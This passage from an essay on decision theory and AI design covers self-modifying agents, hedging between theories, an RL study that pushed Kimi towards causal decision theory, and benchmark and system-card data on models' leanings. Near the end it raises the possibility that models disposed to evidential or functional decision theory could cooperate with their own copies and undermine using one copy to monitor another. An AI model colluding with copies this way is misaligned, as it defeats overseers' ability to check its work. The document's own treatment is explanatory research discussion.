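- If the same predictor read the code yesterday, Δ is 0 and the rewrite loses $1,000.

So if the agent rewrites itself at noon, its successor will always take one box from a predictor who read the code at 12:01 and both boxes from one who read it at 11:59.

The agent finds something wrong with running CDT, but it uses CDT to design the replacement and fixes only what CDT counts as a loss. A follower of FDT thinks the fault survives in the 11:59 case, while a defender of CDT sees no fault there because the forecast is beyond the agent's control. The fourth premise is therefore too strong, since an agent can correct a fault that leaves it worse off by its own standard but will keep the others.

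An EDT agent would treat its rewrite as evidence of what the 11:59 predictor had forecast, so it would take one box from both predictors. But it would make an exception for anything it already knew, such as that Omega's coin had landed tails.

Leaving UDT out of a machine's design may not keep it from ending up with a fixed prior. A machine that starts with CDT or EDT, can easily edit itself and expects to meet predictors has a reason to rewrite itself so that it no longer updates in problems involving them. It would then judge those problems by the probabilities it had when it rewrote itself, which would be better informed than its original ones but just as fixed.

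### Theories that approve of themselves

FDT's supporters count it in the theory's favour that an FDT agent would not need such a rewrite. When the outcome depends only on what the agent would do, FDT already selects the output with the best results, so by its own reckoning no other theory could do better. (Nobody has proved this in general.)

FDT's success by its own standard doesn't show that it is correct, because a hopeless method can also succeed by its own standard. Someone who believes that past patterns always reverse, and whose forecasts have all been wrong, will conclude that her next forecast will be right. Ann and Beth, the two UDT agents who never agree about whether to pay for the same coin, would each approve of their own policy and count the other's as a loss. FDT and updateless EDT can also each be the best theory by its own standard, though they seem to give different answers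 about the smoking lesion, so we can't use this test to choose between them.

Failing the test may not show much either. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz recalls the standard view that being irrational is sometimes useful. A blackmailer would avoid anyone she knew was irrational enough to refuse her, so a likely victim might sensibly take a pill that made him refuse. It doesn't follow that paying is a mistake for someone who hasn't taken the pill. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a rational person doesn't need the pill, but this is the old dispute about acts and dispositions, and self-approval doesn't help settle it.

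An engineer has a different reason to care whether a machine would keep its decision theory, because a machine that would abandon it may soon be running something the engineer never examined. Keeping the theory makes the machine more predictable but also preserves any mistake in it.

### Research that is not a blueprint

People can study a decision theory without building it into an AI, as Dai points out in *On the purposes of decision theory research*. He thinks the research can help people understand how a flawed decision procedure might make an AI dangerous, and make progress on puzzles such as free will. He doesn't offer his work as a specification for a superintelligent machine, and he isn't optimistic that people can solve decision theory definitively. If the aim is to understand these problems, finding an error in UDT is a useful result.

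This answers the charge that the research repeats the original mistake, but whoever builds the AI still faces the problem, because Dai also thinks that any potentially superintelligent AI must be able to find and fix the flaws in its own decision theory. A commenter asked how anyone could trust an AI to do that without first checking it for flaws, and imagined one that others could exploit now but that would repair itself within a century. Such an AI might be easier to build than one with no flaws on its first day, and all would be well if nobody exploited it in the meantime. Dai answered that there is no formal definition of a decision-theoretic flaw and that a definition could have flaws of its own, so researchers couldn't rule out having missed something, however long they searched.

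Whether Alice would repair itself depends on what is wrong with it. An FDT agent with a poor graph of what depends on its output loses money by its own reckoning, so it has a reason to improve the graph. An agent whose prior gives too much weight to lizards has no such reason, because it doesn't count acting to please them as a loss. A nearly right theory can therefore correct itself only if its remaining errors lead to losses the agent recognizes, which isn't guaranteed.

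Dai puts this in terms of a "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which an agent's own corrections would lead it to the right answer. He thinks the decision theory people ordinarily use clearly lies outside the basin for the correct one. But their way of doing philosophy may well lie inside the basin for the correct way of doing philosophy, which could be larger. This is part of why he turned from decision theory to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it.

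### Weighing several theories

A builder who doesn't know which theory is right could give the machine several, with a probability for each. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, quotes a comment by Brian Tomasik applying this to Newcomb's problem. One-boxers would gain about a million dollars if they are right, and two-boxers only a thousand, so someone who is unsure should lean towards one box.

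Let k be the probability the machine assigns to theories that recommend taking one box. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both under those theories, while taking both is worth $1,000 more under CDT. The machine takes one box if k × $979,000 is greater than (1 − k) × $1,000, which is true when k is above about 0.1%.

Tomasik suggested replacing the million with $1,001. If the predictor is perfect, taking one box is then better by only $1 under EDT, and the machine takes both unless k is above 99.9%. The post's author gave this version to seven language models that had all taken one box in the original, and two of them, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched. But DeepSeek had assumed a 99% accurate predictor. At that accuracy, taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff even under EDT ($1,010.01 against $990.99), so DeepSeek's switch may not have been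 a hedge between theories.

The same method applies to updatelessness. Let u be the probability the machine assigns to updateless theories, and suppose it values not burning to death at $10 million.

| Case | Gain from the updateless act, by updateless theories | Loss from it, by updateful theories | The machine does it if u is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $100 | 2% |
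| Bomb | $100 | about $10 million | 99.999% |

The machine would pay Omega even if it only slightly suspected that updateless theories are right, but it would take the box with the bomb only if it were almost certain they are. Many people might find that combination attractive.

However, these sums value a dollar averaged over both results of a toss the same as a dollar the machine can still gain or lose, and neither theory implies that they are equal. For a follower of CDT who has seen tails, the $10,000 on heads is worth nothing. The method also favours whichever theory assigns the highest stakes. If the lizards' reward is large enough, a machine that gives updateless theories a 1% chance of being right will act to please the lizards.

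Dai's argument also applies to the new design, because the list of theories, their probabilities and the exchange rate now make up the fixed framework. Weighing theories is a good precaution if the right one is on the list, but the machine has no way to add it if it's missing. It is also unclear what evidence could change the probabilities, since rival decision theories can make all the same predictions and still recommend different actions.

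### Learning from results

Even if a machine could learn a decision theory by finding out which choices work, somebody would have to define "work". Clifton and a co-author argue that "winning" offers very little guidance. Without substantive assumptions, a very wide range of decisions counts as rational on some readings, while other readings introduce an objective unrelated to what the agent ultimately wants.

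*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) shows how much the scoring matters. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. The model produced 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the others and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

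Suppose half of a large group cooperates:

- Cooperators average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0
- Defectors average 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

Training therefore strengthens defection, from this mix or any other, until everyone defects and gets nothing. If training had instead rewarded whole groups for their total score, cooperation would have won. Scoring each answer while holding the others fixed evaluates it the way CDT does.

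The effect carried over to abstract philosophy. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before training. The researchers caution that they chose a very simple set-up in which the effect would be easy to observe, and that developers are unlikely to train commercial models on twin dilemmas directly. Still, a scoring rule that looks neutral changed Kimi's view without anyone telling it that CDT was correct.

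### Designing for reflection

A builder might also leave the question to the machine. *Indirect decision theory* observes that a person can't write down her utility function, but can define the value of a world as how good she would judge it after idealized reflection. She can evaluate acts the same way. The machine would then choose the act she would judge best after such reflection, and nobody would have to define in advance what "if I did this" means.

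Dai distinguishes two ways of building a machine that does philosophy. A "black-box" design would use the minds of human philosophers as a component, without its builders understanding what those minds do. A "white-box" design would need an algorithm for doing philosophy, which nobody has.

But the builders also fix a method of reflection in advance. They have to decide how long the imagined person reflects, what she reads and whom she talks to, and the machine will use that method to judge any proposed change to it. A commenter on Dai's post called this circular, because we would need a safe AI to solve decision theory and would need the solution to make the AI safe. Dai replied that he saw no way around this except a worldwide agreement not to build such machines until the research is finished, which he doesn't think is feasible. Another commenter said that any solution at this higher level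 is trivially also a solution to decision theory. Dai answered that someone who wants to factor a large number does better to look for an algorithm than for the factors.

The regress is real, but it doesn't make all designs equally bad. Critics of the universal prior also began with a way of judging arguments that they hadn't chosen, so a fixed starting point doesn't by itself prevent an agent from learning that its decision theory was wrong. It matters more whether the agent can treat a good argument as a reason to change. The UDT machine could not do this when it was given the brilliant objection.

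Nobody knows what gives people this ability, but *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* offers several guesses. Perhaps nearly every possible mind has it and utility maximizers are a strange exception, in which case builders would have to make a special effort to leave it out. It may instead be a side effect of something else that evolution selected for, or luck, and builders could then easily fail to reproduce it.

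There may be no correct way of doing philosophy. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suspected that people make up their philosophical standards from their priors and surroundings, and thought that long chains of abstract reasoning go wrong without regular feedback from the world. Another replied that this would make the work more urgent, because if there is no right answer for machines to converge on, people need to decide which approaches they endorse before they hand the question over. That seems correct, and it counts against the most relaxed version of the indirect proposal, on which any sufficiently clever machine could settle the question.

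### Models that nobody programmed with a theory

The agent in Dai's 2010 argument has its decision theory written into its code, but developers train present language models on text and feedback instead of programming a decision theory into them. A model can argue for CDT and then for FDT, and its answer may change with the wording of the question. UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code and treat its correlations with other agents as mathematical problems. People can't do this, as Dai's 2023 list mentions, and a language model ordinarily can't inspect its own weights while it answers.

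So the first premise doesn't describe these systems well. The more realistic danger is that training gives a model a lasting inclination that nobody chose, as Kimi's training could have done if the researchers hadn't been looking for it.

Researchers have begun to measure such inclinations. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, and found that models which understood the theories better also leaned more towards EDT. Epoch AI, a research group, now reports scores on this benchmark, DTBench, which has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, and 130 about the model's own attitudes. Random guessing scores 40% on the first group. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of that group right.

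Judging between the theories takes more than knowing what each one recommends. Cooper and colleagues also tested how closely models' ratings of philosophical arguments match those of experts, and whether the models' opinions are consistent. The best models scored well below the estimated ceiling on both. Part of the difficulty is that training works best where someone can check the answer, and nobody can check which decision theory is right. In an interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether AI's philosophical competence must therefore lag behind its ability in mathematics and coding.

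A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 responses from 15 models on 64 problems and found that the models' attitudes favored EDT over CDT 84% of the time on average. Such figures don't distinguish support for EDT from support for FDT, because the two usually agree where CDT differs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has some evidence on this. Anthropic found that models agreed more with EDT when it let them reason for longer. It then looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

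- In 90, Mythos 5 concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer over CDT's.
- In 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10.

When the researchers who trained Kimi asked other models directly, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100.

Twelve cases are few, and no expert checked whether Mythos 5 was right about what FDT recommends in them. In one transcript it recognized a version of the termite letter from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted which answer seemed to be expected. Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, look different. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post from April 2026, suggests that the model's apparent preference for EDT was really a trend towards something else, and hints that this was FDT. But in the comments, one of the dataset's makers went through 17 questions on which Opus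 4.7 had not fully agreed with EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13, so the model had departed from both, and being updateless made the difference on only two.

A preference for FDT could also have practical effects whether or not FDT is correct. Anthropic notes that models disposed to EDT might cooperate with copies of themselves without contact, and models that follow FDT could do so for similar reasons. This cooperation might make it harder to use one copy to monitor another, though the same disposition could also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with these models.

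The models' agreement is weak evidence that FDT is right, because they learned from human writing. One possible explanation, according to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, is that such views are popular among people who write about decision theory online. This matters more if models take over much of the thinking. Cooper and colleagues expect that once AI can do expert work on reducing AI risk, its output might far exceed what people produce unaided. Some of that work would involve decision theory, and models that had absorbed a preference for FDT from LessWrong would be judging the arguments against it.
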